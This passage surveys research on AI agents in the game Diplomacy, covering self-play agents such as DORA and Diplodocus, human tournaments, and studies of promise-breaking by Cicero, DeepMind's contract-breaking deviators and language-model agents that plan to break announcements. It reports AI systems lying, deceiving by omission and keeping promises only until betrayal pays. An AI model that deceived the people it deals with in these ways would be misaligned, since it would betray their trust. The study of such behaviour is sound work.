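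Here σ(*a*) is the probability of joint action *a* in the equilibrium, and *f*(*s*, *a*) is the position it leads to. The sum is the average value of the next position if everyone plays the equilibrium. The reward *r*(*s*) is zero until the game ends, γ slightly discounts later results, and α controls how far each update moves the old estimate. The researchers prove that a simplified version of this process converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The simplified version considers every legal action and stores a separate value for every position.

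Five strong players played against DORA in the France-against-Austria version of Diplomacy, including the top-ranked player of this version on webDiplomacy. They could practise against it as often as they liked before the games that counted. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged a score of 73% over 13 games as France, which is considered much harder to play.

Some of DORA's 87% average score was luck, because both sides chose their actions partly at random. After each turn, the researchers compared the value of the action DORA had drawn with the average value of its mixed strategy against the opponent's actual orders, and subtracted the difference from DORA's score. This lowered the average to 78%, still well above 50%.

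### DORA with seven players

The researchers then trained DORA for the full no-press game. For comparison, they also trained an agent by a similar method from networks that had learned from human games. This second agent, HumanDNVI-NPU, took its candidate actions from a fixed imitation policy throughout training. The table calls it the human-started agent:

| One agent | Six DipNets | Six SearchBots | Six DORAs | Six human-started agents |
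|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-started agent | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

A single SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six DORAs, and a single DipNet scored almost nothing. But a single DORA scored only 11.0% against six SearchBots, less than an equal one-seventh share. It did better against six DipNets, at 22.8%, but SearchBot scored more than twice as much against the same opponents. An imitation model that used DORA's type of network, with no self-play or search, also scored slightly more than DORA against six DipNets, at 23.4%.

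DORA did poorly even among agents trained the same way. A second trained DORA differed from the first only in its random starting point. One copy of the first scored 7.5% against six of the second, and one copy of the second scored 3.2% against six of the first. The same thing happens in the seven-player version of Matching, where each player fails in the other's group.

Agents from separate runs of Anthony and colleagues' methods were much more compatible with each other. When one agent played six others trained by the same method in different runs, it averaged between 12.7% and 14.4%. Those runs had all started from human play and continued to draw candidate actions from it, while the two DORAs had no common starting point.

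### Several equilibria or unfinished training?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe these results as the first strong evidence that Diplomacy has several equilibria. A simpler explanation would be that the seven-player DORA hadn't finished learning. Seven-player games last four to five times as long as two-player games, and computing each equilibrium takes about three times as many operations. To save time, the researchers used a smaller network and, early in training, left out double-oracle search, the step that finds overlooked actions.

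Some evidence supports this explanation. An agent trained from scratch for 300,000 updates without double-oracle search scored 3.5% against six SearchBots. After 60,000 more updates with double-oracle search, it scored 8.0%. DORA itself reached 11.0% after 600,000 updates, so a longer run might have passed 14.3%.

But unfinished training doesn't explain why SearchBot did so badly against six DORAs. If DORA were just a weaker player, a lone SearchBot should have beaten them easily. Unfinished training also doesn't easily explain why the human-started agent got worse against human-like opponents as it trained more. Its score against six SearchBots fell from 36.3% after 50,000 updates to 34.3% after 100,000 and 28.4% after 300,000. A version that also updated the policy behind its candidate actions scored even lower, at 20.5% after 100,000 updates and 18.6% after 300,000.

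In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues retrained DORA and entered it in a tournament with people, where it averaged 13% over 50 games. Three experts reviewed some of these games without knowing which agent had played them. One wrote that DORA seemed to "misjudge what humans are likely to do", for example by repeatedly expecting a neighbour not to attack. Another said that it made easily avoidable blunders even when it wasn't trying to work with anyone. These comments suggest that DORA was unfamiliar with human conventions and was also a weak player.

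Both explanations are probably partly right. The experiments show that self-play can produce incompatible ways of playing, and that the starting point affects which one emerges. They don't prove that any of these is an equilibrium, because that would require showing that no agent playing against six copies of DORA could do better than a seventh copy would, and the experiments tested only a few agents. A trained exploiter usually beat even the two-player version of DORA, so the seven-player version is probably not very close to an exact equilibrium.

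Bakhtin and colleagues argue in the 2022 paper that even with infinite computing power and memory, self-play can fail to produce an agent that plays well with people in games that involve cooperation, because people use only a few of the many possible conventions. For example, an agent that learned to communicate only with copies of itself would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

Some researchers have tried to train agents that cooperate well with people without using any human data. Bakhtin and colleagues cite such work from 2020 and 2021, and say it had some success in simplified settings but hadn't been shown to compete with people in large games. They instead used human games throughout training.

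### piKL adds a penalty for unusual play

Starting from human play isn't enough if training is then free to drift away from it. A method called piKL, which Jacob and colleagues introduced in 2022, pulls the agent back towards human play whenever it searches for an equilibrium. Bakhtin and colleagues write the quantity that each player tries to maximise as

*ũ*(π) = *u*(π) − λ *D*(π ‖ τ)

where *u*(π) is the player's expected reward when it follows policy π and the other players' policies are fixed. The *anchor policy* τ is an imitation policy trained on human games. *D* is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far the player's policy is from the anchor:

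*D*(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(*a*) log(π(*a*) / τ(*a*))

It is zero if the two policies are identical and large if the player often chooses actions that people almost never choose. The number λ scales the penalty.

To find a policy, the program plays the current turn against itself many times, as in regret matching, but uses a different update rule. On round *t*, it chooses each action with a probability proportional to

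exp[(*Q*(*a*) + λ log τ(*a*)) / (κ + λ)]

*Q*(*a*) is the average reward the action would have earned in the earlier rounds. The *temperature* κ makes early choices more random and shrinks towards zero over the rounds. After many rounds, the probability is therefore roughly proportional to τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ).

For example, suppose that people in France's position choose a familiar action 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time. The familiar action has an expected score of 0.20 and the unusual one 0.25. If these values stay fixed, the rule gives:

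| λ | Familiar action | Unusual action |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 90% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 84.5% | 15.5% |
| 0.01 | 5.7% | 94.3% |
| 0.0001 | almost 0% | almost 100% |

With a large λ, the agent copies people even when another action has a higher expected score, while with a small λ it takes the better action almost every time. If both actions had the same expected score, it would choose them 90% and 10% of the time, as people do, at any λ above zero. The agent can therefore use the human data to choose between two equally good conventions, such as which ally attacks Munich and which supports.

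The penalty is much larger for actions that people rarely play. When λ is 0.01, an action that people choose once in a million times needs an expected score about 0.14 higher than their usual choice to become equally likely. When λ is 0.1, it needs a score about 1.4 higher, which is impossible because scores range from 0 to 1.

### Different players, different λ

With a single λ, predicting the other players accurately conflicts with playing well. A large λ better predicts what most people will do, but it also makes the agent repeat their mistakes. Lowering λ makes the agent stronger, but the agent then assumes the other players are as willing as it is to depart from human habits.

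Bakhtin and colleagues therefore changed piKL so that every player draws a new λ from a set of values on each round of the search. This models a population where some players stick closely to convention and others look harder for the best action. The agent finds an equilibrium for this mixed population but chooses its own action with a low λ. It expects the others to play fairly conventionally and takes advantage of that.

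The resulting agent, Diplodocus, used this method both in self-play and to choose actions during games. One version, *Diplodocus-Low*, trained with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and the other, *Diplodocus-High*, with 0.01 and 0.1. In games, both used 0.0001 for their own actions except on the first turn, when they used 0.01 to make their openings more varied and closer to human ones.

With the penalty, self-play no longer drifted away from human play. Diplodocus-High's score against six human-like search agents rose considerably during training, while its policy still predicted people's orders well. DORA did far worse on both measures, and so did an agent that started from human play but trained without the penalty. The improvement came from using the new search in training as well as in games, since using it only in games, with networks trained on human data alone, brought little or no benefit.

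This method's guarantee is also limited to two-player zero-sum games, where the researchers prove that it converges to a unique equilibrium of the game with the penalty included. With seven players, the evidence for it is experimental.

### Diplodocus plays people

The researchers first tested the agents in games where each power was played by a program drawn at random from a mixed group. Diplodocus-Low scored an average of 29% and Diplodocus-High 28%. The human-started agent from the DORA experiments, retrained for this test, scored 20%, and DORA scored 13%. BRBot, an agent trained only to play a best response to the imitation policy, scored 18%. However, five of the eight programs in the basic group used the same kind of search as Diplodocus, which may have helped Diplodocus.

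The more important test was a tournament of 200 no-press games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, and each of the four agents played 50 games. Players were anonymous, and the people knew that one of their opponents was an AI but not which one. They were paid by the hour to give them less reason to collude. Turns lasted five minutes, and games ended at a random point after several game years.

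The researchers computed Elo ratings that took into account the strength of the opponents and the country each player had. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, including the agents, the results were:

| Participant | Rank | Elo | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Best-rated human | 2 | 162 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
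| BRBot | 6 | 119 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | −20 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

The margins are one standard error, and they are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people. The 4-point difference between Diplodocus-High and BRBot is smaller than its standard error of nearly 6. The 14-point difference between Diplodocus-High and DORA is almost three times its standard error of 5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The contractor running the tournament also mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

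BRBot's result shows how well an agent can do by training only against a fixed policy that imitates human play. But the imitation policy blunders more than real people do, so the agent learns to rely on mistakes that real opponents may never make. Diplodocus trains against players who are human-like but somewhat better than the imitation policy.

The three experts who criticised DORA also reviewed the other agents, again without knowing which was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to work with, but they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low "Exceptional" and another "Very weak". Each had seen only seven of its games, and no two experts saw the same ones. One expert preferred Diplodocus-Low as an ally because its signals were clear, and complained that Diplodocus-High often kept proposing the same alliance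 after the other player had turned it down.

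## Promises, signals and betrayal

One of the experts who reviewed Diplodocus-Low's games liked its clear signals, although it could communicate only through its orders. In a press game, players can also make promises, but the rules don't require them to keep their word. They have to decide which promises to believe and how long to keep their own.

### Broken promises and lies

Suppose France has an army in Burgundy and tells Germany that it will support a German move from Ruhr to Belgium. For this to work, the two must *coordinate*, which means choosing orders that fit together. Germany must also *trust* France if moving without the promised support would leave Germany worse off, for example because the army's departure from Ruhr exposes Munich. Coordination doesn't always require trust, as when drivers keep to the same side of the road because nobody gains by doing otherwise.

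France's promise is a non-binding *commitment*, a statement that it will do something. Economists call such messages *cheap talk* because the sender gives up nothing by sending them and they don't oblige anyone to do anything.

If the French army attacks Munich instead, France has broken its commitment. It lied if it was already planning the attack when it made the promise, but it changed its mind if it meant to help and then learned from Italy that Munich would be empty. France could also deceive Germany without saying anything false, by keeping quiet about its change of plan.

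The orders show that France broke its promise but not why. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, use a definition that needs only the messages and the orders. A player breaks a commitment if

*a*_msg ∉ *A*_final

where *a*_msg is the action the player promised and *A*_final is the player's final set of orders. They count an unannounced change of plan as deception, because the other player goes on relying on the old one. This captures the harm done, but it treats an honest change of mind in the same way as a lie.

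### When an unenforceable promise carries information

Cheap talk can be completely believable. In an example from DORA's researchers, France in Burgundy and Italy in Tyrolia both want to drive a German army out of Munich, and one must attack while the other supports. Suppose success is worth 2 to the attacker and 1 to the supporter, who also benefits from a weaker Germany, and failure is worth 0 to both. If they can't talk and neither has a better claim to Munich, in equilibrium each attacks two-thirds of the time. They then succeed only four times in nine, and each gets an average payoff of 2/3.

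One message from France, "I'll attack, you support", solves the problem. If Italy believes it, Italy's best response is to support, and if France expects that support, it wants to attack. France has no reason to send the message unless it plans to attack. France gets 2 and Italy gets 1, so both do better than before.

A promise not to attack is different, because France wants Germany to leave their border unguarded whether it plans to keep the peace or to invade. France would make the same promise in both cases, so Germany learns nothing from it if the two will never deal with each other again.

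The promise becomes more informative when both players have a future to protect. In the earlier border example, peace was worth 2 centres to each side and a one-sided attack was worth 3. Suppose they face this choice every year, an attack ends the peace for good, and neither gains anything from the other afterwards. If France gives each year δ times the weight of the year before, keeping the promise is worth

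2 + 2δ + 2δ² + ... = 2/(1 − δ)

and breaking it is worth 3. France should keep its word if δ is above 1/3. If the attack were worth 10, perhaps because it would nearly win the game, δ would have to be above 4/5. Germany should therefore look at France's position as well as its words. The same promise is worth less near the end of the game, when there is little left to gain from staying friends.

Trust also creates the opportunity for a stab. An attack across that border gains three centres if Germany has left it open and none if Germany has guarded it. Allies who trust each other fully can send nearly all their units elsewhere, which strengthens the alliance but leaves each partner easy to attack. A player who intends to stab does best to wait until the ally is exposed and can no longer hit back.

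### Orders as signals

Players in no-press games have worked out ways to communicate through orders, several of which Paquette and colleagues list. A player can threaten war by moving units up to a border, suggest a move by supporting it, or propose a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland, which no unit can enter. Some sites accept impossible orders without carrying them out, so players can use those as signals too. Russia might order its army in St Petersburg to support a move from Paris to London, to hint that France should attack England.

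A player can send a message without using a unit's turn, but a support order uses one up. Support is therefore better evidence of goodwill, although the player gives up very little if the unit has nothing else to do.

The foreign supports that Paquette and colleagues counted before and after self-play also show how well people cooperate with and without messages. The researchers call them *cross-power supports* and use two ratios, where "effective" again means that the attack or defence would have failed without the support:

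cross-power support ratio = cross-power supports / all supports

effective cross-power support ratio = effective cross-power supports / cross-power supports

The last column of the table multiplies the two, which gives effective cross-power supports as a share of all supports:

| Games | Cross-power ratio | Effective ratio | Share of all supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, no messages | 14.7% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
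| Humans, public messages | 11.8% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| Humans, private messages | 14.4% | 23.6% | 3.4% |
| DipNet, imitation | 7.4% | 10.2% | 0.75% |
| DipNet, after self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% | 0.48% |
| DipNet without the board | 12.1% | 0.62% | 0.08% |

People supported each other about equally often whether or not they could send private messages, but their supports were three times as likely to matter when they could. This fits the Munich example, where a message helps two players who already want to cooperate. Paquette and colleagues also read it as evidence that cheap talk promotes cooperation between players with shared interests.

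Players chose which kind of game to join, so the comparison isn't an experiment. The measure also doesn't count supports that worked by discouraging an attack. In a no-press game, some supports that had no effect on the board were probably meant as messages, so a low ratio doesn't necessarily mean the players failed to cooperate.

Counting supports isn't enough. The version of DipNet that had no board input supported other powers more often than the full model did, but its support was almost never useful.

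### What players say before a stab

Players use private messages both to coordinate and to hide an attack. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) looked for warning signs of betrayal in 145,000 messages from 249 online games. In one exchange, Germany proposed a joint campaign. Austria called it "a perfect plan", thanked its "Bruder", and then immediately invaded Germany.

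The researchers identified friendships from the orders. Two players were friends if they had supported each other at least twice in a row over at least three seasons, with no gap of more than five seasons between friendly acts. A friendship ended in betrayal if at least two hostile acts followed, such as invading the other player's territory or supporting an enemy. Whoever attacked first was the betrayer. Bounces didn't count as hostile, because allies sometimes arrange them to keep a province empty.

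Friends were about five times as likely to become enemies as enemies were to become friends. The chance that a friendship would end fell from 35% after two seasons of mutual help to 23% after ten or more. The researchers matched each betrayal with a lasting friendship of similar length from a similar stage of a game, to separate the effect of language from the effect of time.

The analysis covered only messages sent before the last friendly act. Future betrayers wrote more positively than players in the matched friendships and used fewer words about future plans than their victims did. As the betrayal approached, the betrayers became even more positive but less polite, while their victims became more polite and made more requests.

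These signs were weak. A statistical model that used them distinguished friendships that would end in betrayal from lasting ones 57% of the time, compared with 52% by chance. A second model was used to identify the last season before a betrayal. Such seasons made up 14% of its data. It did better than chance but raised many false alarms, although 39% of these came within two seasons of the last friendly act.

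Niculae and colleagues write that their model outperformed the players, who hadn't seen the betrayals coming. This result follows largely from how the researchers chose the cases. They included a betrayal only if the victim was still acting as a friend just before it, so players who became suspicious and stopped helping in time aren't counted as successes.

### Lies labelled by the players

Niculae and colleagues could see who attacked an ally but not which messages were lies. In 2020, Peskov and colleagues asked Diplomacy players to mark whether each message they sent was a lie and whether they thought each message they received was one. The researchers told the players that lying typically means saying something you know to be false in order to deceive the listener.

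*Should I Trust You?* (2025), a paper on detecting deception, uses keywords to sort lies from this collection into false promises about moves, pretended friendship, withheld information and false excuses. In one example, Austria offers to support another player into Kiel in exchange for support into Bulgaria, but never gives the support. Both a language model and the paper's detector, CTRL-D, detected this lie. CTRL-D missed another lie because it misread the proposed moves.

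Wongkamjan and colleagues used the same labels in 24 games that mixed people with copies of Cicero, Meta's agent for the full game. Of the 2,276 messages that people received from other people, the senders labelled 45 as lies. The receivers suspected 162 of being lies, including five of those 45. Picking 162 messages at random would have caught about three.

People lied more often to Cicero than to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues report rates of 3.7% and 0.6%, but they divide the lies to each kind of opponent by all the messages that people sent. Dividing by only the messages sent to that kind of opponent gives about 5.3% for Cicero and 2.0% for people. The researchers suggest that people lied more readily to Cicero because they thought it wouldn't hold a grudge.

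### Agents that make contracts

What happens if agents do hold grudges? Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, tested this at DeepMind. They took no-press agents from the work of Anthony and colleagues and let them make contracts for the coming turn, using two protocols:

- Under *Mutual Proposal*, two agents can agree only to keep the peace. Neither may attack the other's units, enter or hold the other's supply centres, or help anyone else do so. The contract takes effect if both propose it.
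- Under *Propose-Choose*, an agent can offer each of the others a contract that lists every order for both sides. Each agent then picks one contract from those it has offered or received. Two agents have a deal only if they pick the same one, so a contract that mostly benefits the proposer will probably fail.

To evaluate a contract, an agent simulates the next turn many times. It removes the actions that the contract forbids, samples from the rest and estimates how likely each side would be to win from the resulting positions. To choose between contracts, it uses the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises

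(*u*_i − *d*_i) × (*u*_j − *d*_j)

where *u*_i and *u*_j are the two players' expected results with the deal, and *d*_i and *d*_j are their results without it. Suppose France and Germany each have a 10% chance of winning without a deal. A contract that raises these chances to 16% and 11% scores 6 × 1 = 6, while one that raises both to 13% scores 3 × 3 = 9. The agents prefer the second contract, although it adds less to their combined chances.

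When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents under Propose-Choose and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. The advantage grew with the number of agents that could negotiate, because each had more possible partners.

### Breaking contracts and punishing it

Kramár and colleagues then made the contracts non-binding. A *Simple Deviator* agrees to contracts but chooses its orders as if it hadn't. A *Conditional Deviator* predicts its partner's orders by assuming the partner will keep the contract, then looks for the best response, even if the contract forbids it. Both did better than agents that always kept their word, and Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often.

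The researchers tried two defences. *Binary Negotiators* refuse to deal with an agent for the rest of the game once it has broken a contract with them. This greatly reduced the deviators' advantage and sometimes removed it. *Sanctioning Agents* go further and choose actions that maximise

*V*_i − α*V*_j

where *V*_i is the agent's own chance of winning and *V*_j is the deviator's. The researchers set α to 1, so harming the deviator mattered as much as helping oneself. DeepMind's *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, a summary of the study, calls this "an opponent with a grudge". When most of the players were Sanctioning Agents, Conditional Deviators won much less often than they did.

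The researchers then built a cleverer cheat, the *Learned Deviator*, which keeps its contracts until it can gain enough from a breach and the other players are too weak to punish it effectively. They tested many thresholds for both conditions against six Sanctioning Agents and kept the most successful.

The best Learned Deviator kept 99.8% of its contracts under Mutual Proposal and 99.7% under Propose-Choose. When it broke one, it typically did so around turn 82 of 101, or turn 93 of 110. It won just over half of those games, but it betrayed only from strong positions, so the betrayals may not have caused the wins. Overall, it won only 1.7% more often than a Sanctioning Agent under Mutual Proposal and 1.0% more often under Propose-Choose.

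The threat of punishment therefore made a selfish agent almost completely reliable without teaching it to value honesty. Humans also often keep their promises until one decisive stab late in the game. Kramár and colleagues think the rules of Diplomacy may encourage this, since a player gains by breaking an agreement when the victim can no longer respond.

Punishment isn't a stable solution, however. It hurts the punisher too, so an agent that could keep learning might stop punishing or start breaking contracts itself. The researchers suggest that reputations carried over from one game to the next could help. Their agents also had an easier job than people do, because each contract stated exactly which orders it allowed, so they could always tell who had broken it. When Calhamer's Californians made alliances binding, they spent their whole game arguing about who had broken them.

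### How Cicero connects words to plans

Cicero had to negotiate in ordinary English with people who hadn't agreed to any protocol. Meta built it from a planning program and a 2.7-billion-parameter language model that was further trained on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*).

Cicero's language model had to learn how messages relate to orders, but many players in the games it was trained on had lied or later changed their plans. The researchers therefore labelled each message with an *intent*, the set of actions that the sender and receiver would probably take if the conversation ended there. To predict these actions, they trained another model only on situations in which players seemed to be telling the truth about their orders. The language model then learned to write messages that matched a given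 intent.

During a game, Cicero repeats these steps:

1. **Predict the other players.** It estimates what people would do given the board and the messages. It then adjusts these predictions using piKL, on the assumption that players also look after their own interests.
2. **Choose its own action.** It looks for orders that do well against the predicted actions, with a small penalty for orders that don't fit its conversations.
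3. **Choose an intent for a message.** For itself, it uses the action it currently plans to play. For the other player, it considers actions that the player is likely to accept and picks the one that is best for Cicero.
4. **Write a message** that fits this intent.
5. **Filter the message.** Several checks remove nonsense, messages that contradict the intent, and messages that would hurt Cicero's position, for example by revealing an attack.

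It plans again every time it sends or receives a message. When the turn ends, it plays its latest plan.

In one example, Cicero plays France and proposes ending a war with England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that the English fleet will retreat, and withdraws its own. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack, so it keeps its armies on the coast to defend and sends its fleet to attack Edinburgh. If England agrees only on condition that France empties Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies in place, because leaving would expose it too much.

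Cicero estimates what people usually do after such a message and what the sender would gain from doing something else. It doesn't classify the message as a lie or not. This is similar to the reasoning about France's promise to Germany, except that Cicero's calculation covers only the current turn and leaves out how a broken promise will affect a relationship later in the game.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. The researchers didn't tell the opponents which games included an AI, and none of the messages during the games suggested that they had noticed.

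### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues write that they controlled Cicero's messages to make it "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*, team member Mike Lewis wrote that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab" but that "sometimes it changes its mind". Posting on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, the team likewise said that Cicero might not follow through on what it had discussed but didn't intentionally lie to mislead opponents.

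Park, Goldstein and colleagues disagree in *AI Deception* (2023). They went through Cicero's messages and found what they call "premeditated deception", in which Cicero, playing France, made a commitment it never intended to keep. They also found broken agreements, including an attack on Russia that Cicero then tried to justify, and outright lies. In one lie, it pretended to have a girlfriend, which may have made it seem more trustworthy as a human player.

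Cicero's design explains how it could deceive people even though its messages started from its real plans:

- It could make a promise to one player, receive a message from another and change its plan. Nothing in the design required it to warn the first player.
- Its messages didn't always match its plans. Experts judged that 93% of messages fitted the plan before filtering, and the filter for contradictions caught 65% of them in a separate test while removing 24% of all messages. As a rough estimate, about 3% of the messages it sent would have contradicted its plan, or about four per game.
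- For later turns, intents came from a model that imitated people. A promise about next year therefore reflected what a human might do, and Cicero's planner hadn't chosen it.
- Intents covered only orders. They did nothing to make other statements true, such as claims about its personal life.
- It could mislead by omission, because one filter held back messages that would reveal too much.

The planner also gave little weight to keeping promises. Cicero chose the action with the highest value of

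*u*(*a*) + λ log τ(*a*)

where *u*(*a*) is the expected score, τ(*a*) is the probability that a person would choose the action after the same conversation, and λ is 0.003. People usually keep their promises, so τ is lower for an action that breaks one. But suppose a person would be ten times as likely to keep a particular promise as to break it. Cicero would still break it to gain more than 0.003 × ln 10, or about 0.7% of the total score.

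The makers' claim is therefore a fair description of how Cicero was meant to write about its current orders, but too strong a description of how it treated the other players. It usually wrote what it planned at the time, but it could drop the plan a minute later for a tiny gain. From the outside, such a player is hard to tell from a liar. It is harder to tell from the messages alone whether the deception was "premeditated", since a message that contradicts the plan could be a mistake by the language model.

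The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* makes the opposite criticism, that Cicero "always plays straight" and that opponents who knew this could exploit it. This isn't quite right either, because Cicero did break promises. But the article is right that honesty works less well for a player everyone knows to be harmless, because neighbours can leave their borders with that player unguarded.

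### Tactics or persuasion?

Cicero's league result doesn't show how much of its success came from talking. To find out, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games between seven copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four couldn't. The messages were ordinary English in some games, statements limited to game actions in others, and random messages from old human games in the rest.

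Real messages made almost no difference. Even the most useful kind, statements about game actions, gained a player only 0.2 centres more than random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 centres. Kramár's agents had gained much more from communicating, but they could agree on exact orders for both sides and had to carry them out. Cicero's copies also shared the same planner and could probably predict each other fairly well without talking, so the experiment doesn't prove that Cicero's messages were useless with people.

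The 24 mixed games give more direct evidence. Each had two to four people, who knew that Cicero was playing, and copies of Cicero filled the other places. Cicero won 20 games, though the result is less one-sided than it sounds because it held 99 of the 168 places (59%). For every country, Cicero also finished with more centres on average than people did. As Austria, for example, it averaged 7.9, compared with 1.0 for people.

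To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned orders before negotiating. They counted a player as persuaded if the final orders included a suggested action that hadn't been in the original plan. Both people and Cicero made suggestions in about 8% of their messages, with these success rates:

| Who made the suggestion | To a person | To Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 21.1% | 8.6% |
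| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

People were about twice as good as Cicero at persuading other people. They also suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from humans. The difference may partly reflect distrust of AI, since players became quite good at recognising Cicero by the end of a game.

The researchers' detector flagged broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. Only about half of the flagged cases were real, and Cicero sent about twice as many messages per player as people did. The number of flagged cases per player was therefore almost the same, at 1.3 per game for Cicero and 1.4 for people.

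Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said of Cicero's messages in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), "It's not reflective of what it's actually doing." The detected rate of broken commitments doesn't support so broad a claim, although the detector missed vague promises, such as agreements to form an alliance. The study supports the narrower conclusion that Cicero won mainly through tactics and was less persuasive than its human opponents.

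### Language agents that plan to break their word

To tell a lie from a change of mind, researchers need to know what an agent was planning before it made a promise. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded these plans for three language models in simpler games than Diplomacy. Five agents played ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group and then chose what to do. A broken announcement counted as *premeditated* if the agent had already planned a different action and then took it.

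In the Diner's Dilemma, for example, the agents split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order an expensive meal. Everyone gets 3 points if all order cheaply and 2 if all order expensively. Each model's honesty varied enormously between games:

| Model | Lowest rate of broken announcements | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | 0.0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
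| Llama-4-Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |

In Weakest Link, the reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so agents benefit from knowing what the others will really do. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, each agent would rather someone else make the sacrifice that benefits everyone. But incentives don't explain every result. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama broke 98.4% of its announcements, saying it would order an expensive meal and then ordering a cheap one, which helped the group.

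In the games with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the breaks were premeditated. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where 4.5% of its breaks were premeditated, so it mostly changed course after announcing. Shi and colleagues warn that a written plan may not reflect how a model reaches its decision. Their prompts also reminded each agent of its private plan just before it acted, which probably made it more likely to follow the plan.

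Some models became more honest with experience. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma but only 6% in the next, and between 12% and 28% after that. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, they began by promising cheap meals and ordering expensive ones. By the fourth round, they were truthfully announcing expensive meals, and their ratings of each other's trustworthiness had risen from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5. But they had not learned to cooperate, and their payoffs stayed at 2 throughout.

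An agent that took promises seriously could also do badly in a mixed group. A single Llama among four copies of Claude averaged 0.02 points, while the Claudes averaged 2.62. Llama tended to order a cheap meal when the others announced cheap meals, but the others ordered expensive ones anyway. This gap lasted all ten rounds. DORA had a similar problem in Diplomacy, where an agent used to one group's conventions did badly in another.

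These games have fixed payoffs and public announcements, and no player can form a private alliance against another. The rates therefore don't predict how often the same models would break promises in Diplomacy.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a companion study of single-round games, suggests that a model can also break a promise without having lied or changed its mind. In 4,724 of 8,815 broken promises, the model's reasoning never mentioned the promise. GPT-5-nano, for example, announced that it would catch one fish, then worked out that catching five would be the best choice for itself and did so. Like the Simple Deviator, it chose its action as if it had made no promise.

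## What a Diplomacy score measures

An agent plays with six other players, so its score depends on them as well as on the agent. The score also depends on which country the agent plays and how many games the researchers can run. For language models, the wording of the prompt and the description of the board also affect the score.

### Strength depends on the opponents

The results for DORA, the agent that learned without human games, show how misleading a single test can be. DORA looked far stronger than SearchBot when one SearchBot played against six DORAs, but one DORA playing against six SearchBots scored less than an equal share.

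Tests against weak opponents can also favour the wrong agent. Of the three agents that Anthony and colleagues trained, FPPI-1 did best against six DipNets and worst when the three played each other. Benchmarks that use little compute often fill the other six places with copies of one weak program, which rewards agents that happen to exploit that program's mistakes.

A single success can be due in large part to a neighbour's mistake. Duffy and colleagues describe a game in which Kimi-K2, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot, played France, and the much smaller Devstral-Small played Italy. In Fall 1906, France demanded that Italy pull its armies back from Tyrolia and Venice. In return, France would move an army to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarised zone. Italy complied fully. France then noted in its private diary that the army in Tuscany was well placed to take Rome, and it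 invaded Italy in Spring 1908.

In another game, Kimi-K2 was Turkey and OpenAI's o3 was Russia. Russia demanded Constantinople in exchange for a ceasefire, and Turkey gave it up although it could have defended itself. Russia then attacked Ankara and eliminated Turkey within two years. Near the end, Russia asked Turkey to disband its last fleet in return for an "honourable exit" and a promise not to bother Turkey in future games. Turkey agreed, and also told Russia what Italy was planning.

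Duffy and colleagues conclude that Kimi-K2 dominates weak opponents and submits to strong ones. Its play did look ruthless in one group and helpless in another, but two games are too few to establish their conclusion, especially since Kimi-K2 was already winning in the first and under attack in the second.

Ratings have the same limitation. Softmax's *Cogplomacy* is an online league in which Claude plays every seat except any run by simple scripts, so people compete by writing prompts. The league hides the entries' names during games so that they can't recognise old allies, and it reassigns the countries each game. By round 475, its seven entries had ratings between 850 and 1158. Since a game needs seven players, each entry faces the same six opponents every time. The top rating belongs to the prompt that does best against those six, and a newcomer with an unusual style could change the order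 without any of the others getting better or worse.

### How many games are enough?

Suppose every game has exactly one winner, so an agent with no advantage wins 14.3% of its games. If a better agent's true win rate is 20%, how many games would it take to detect the difference?

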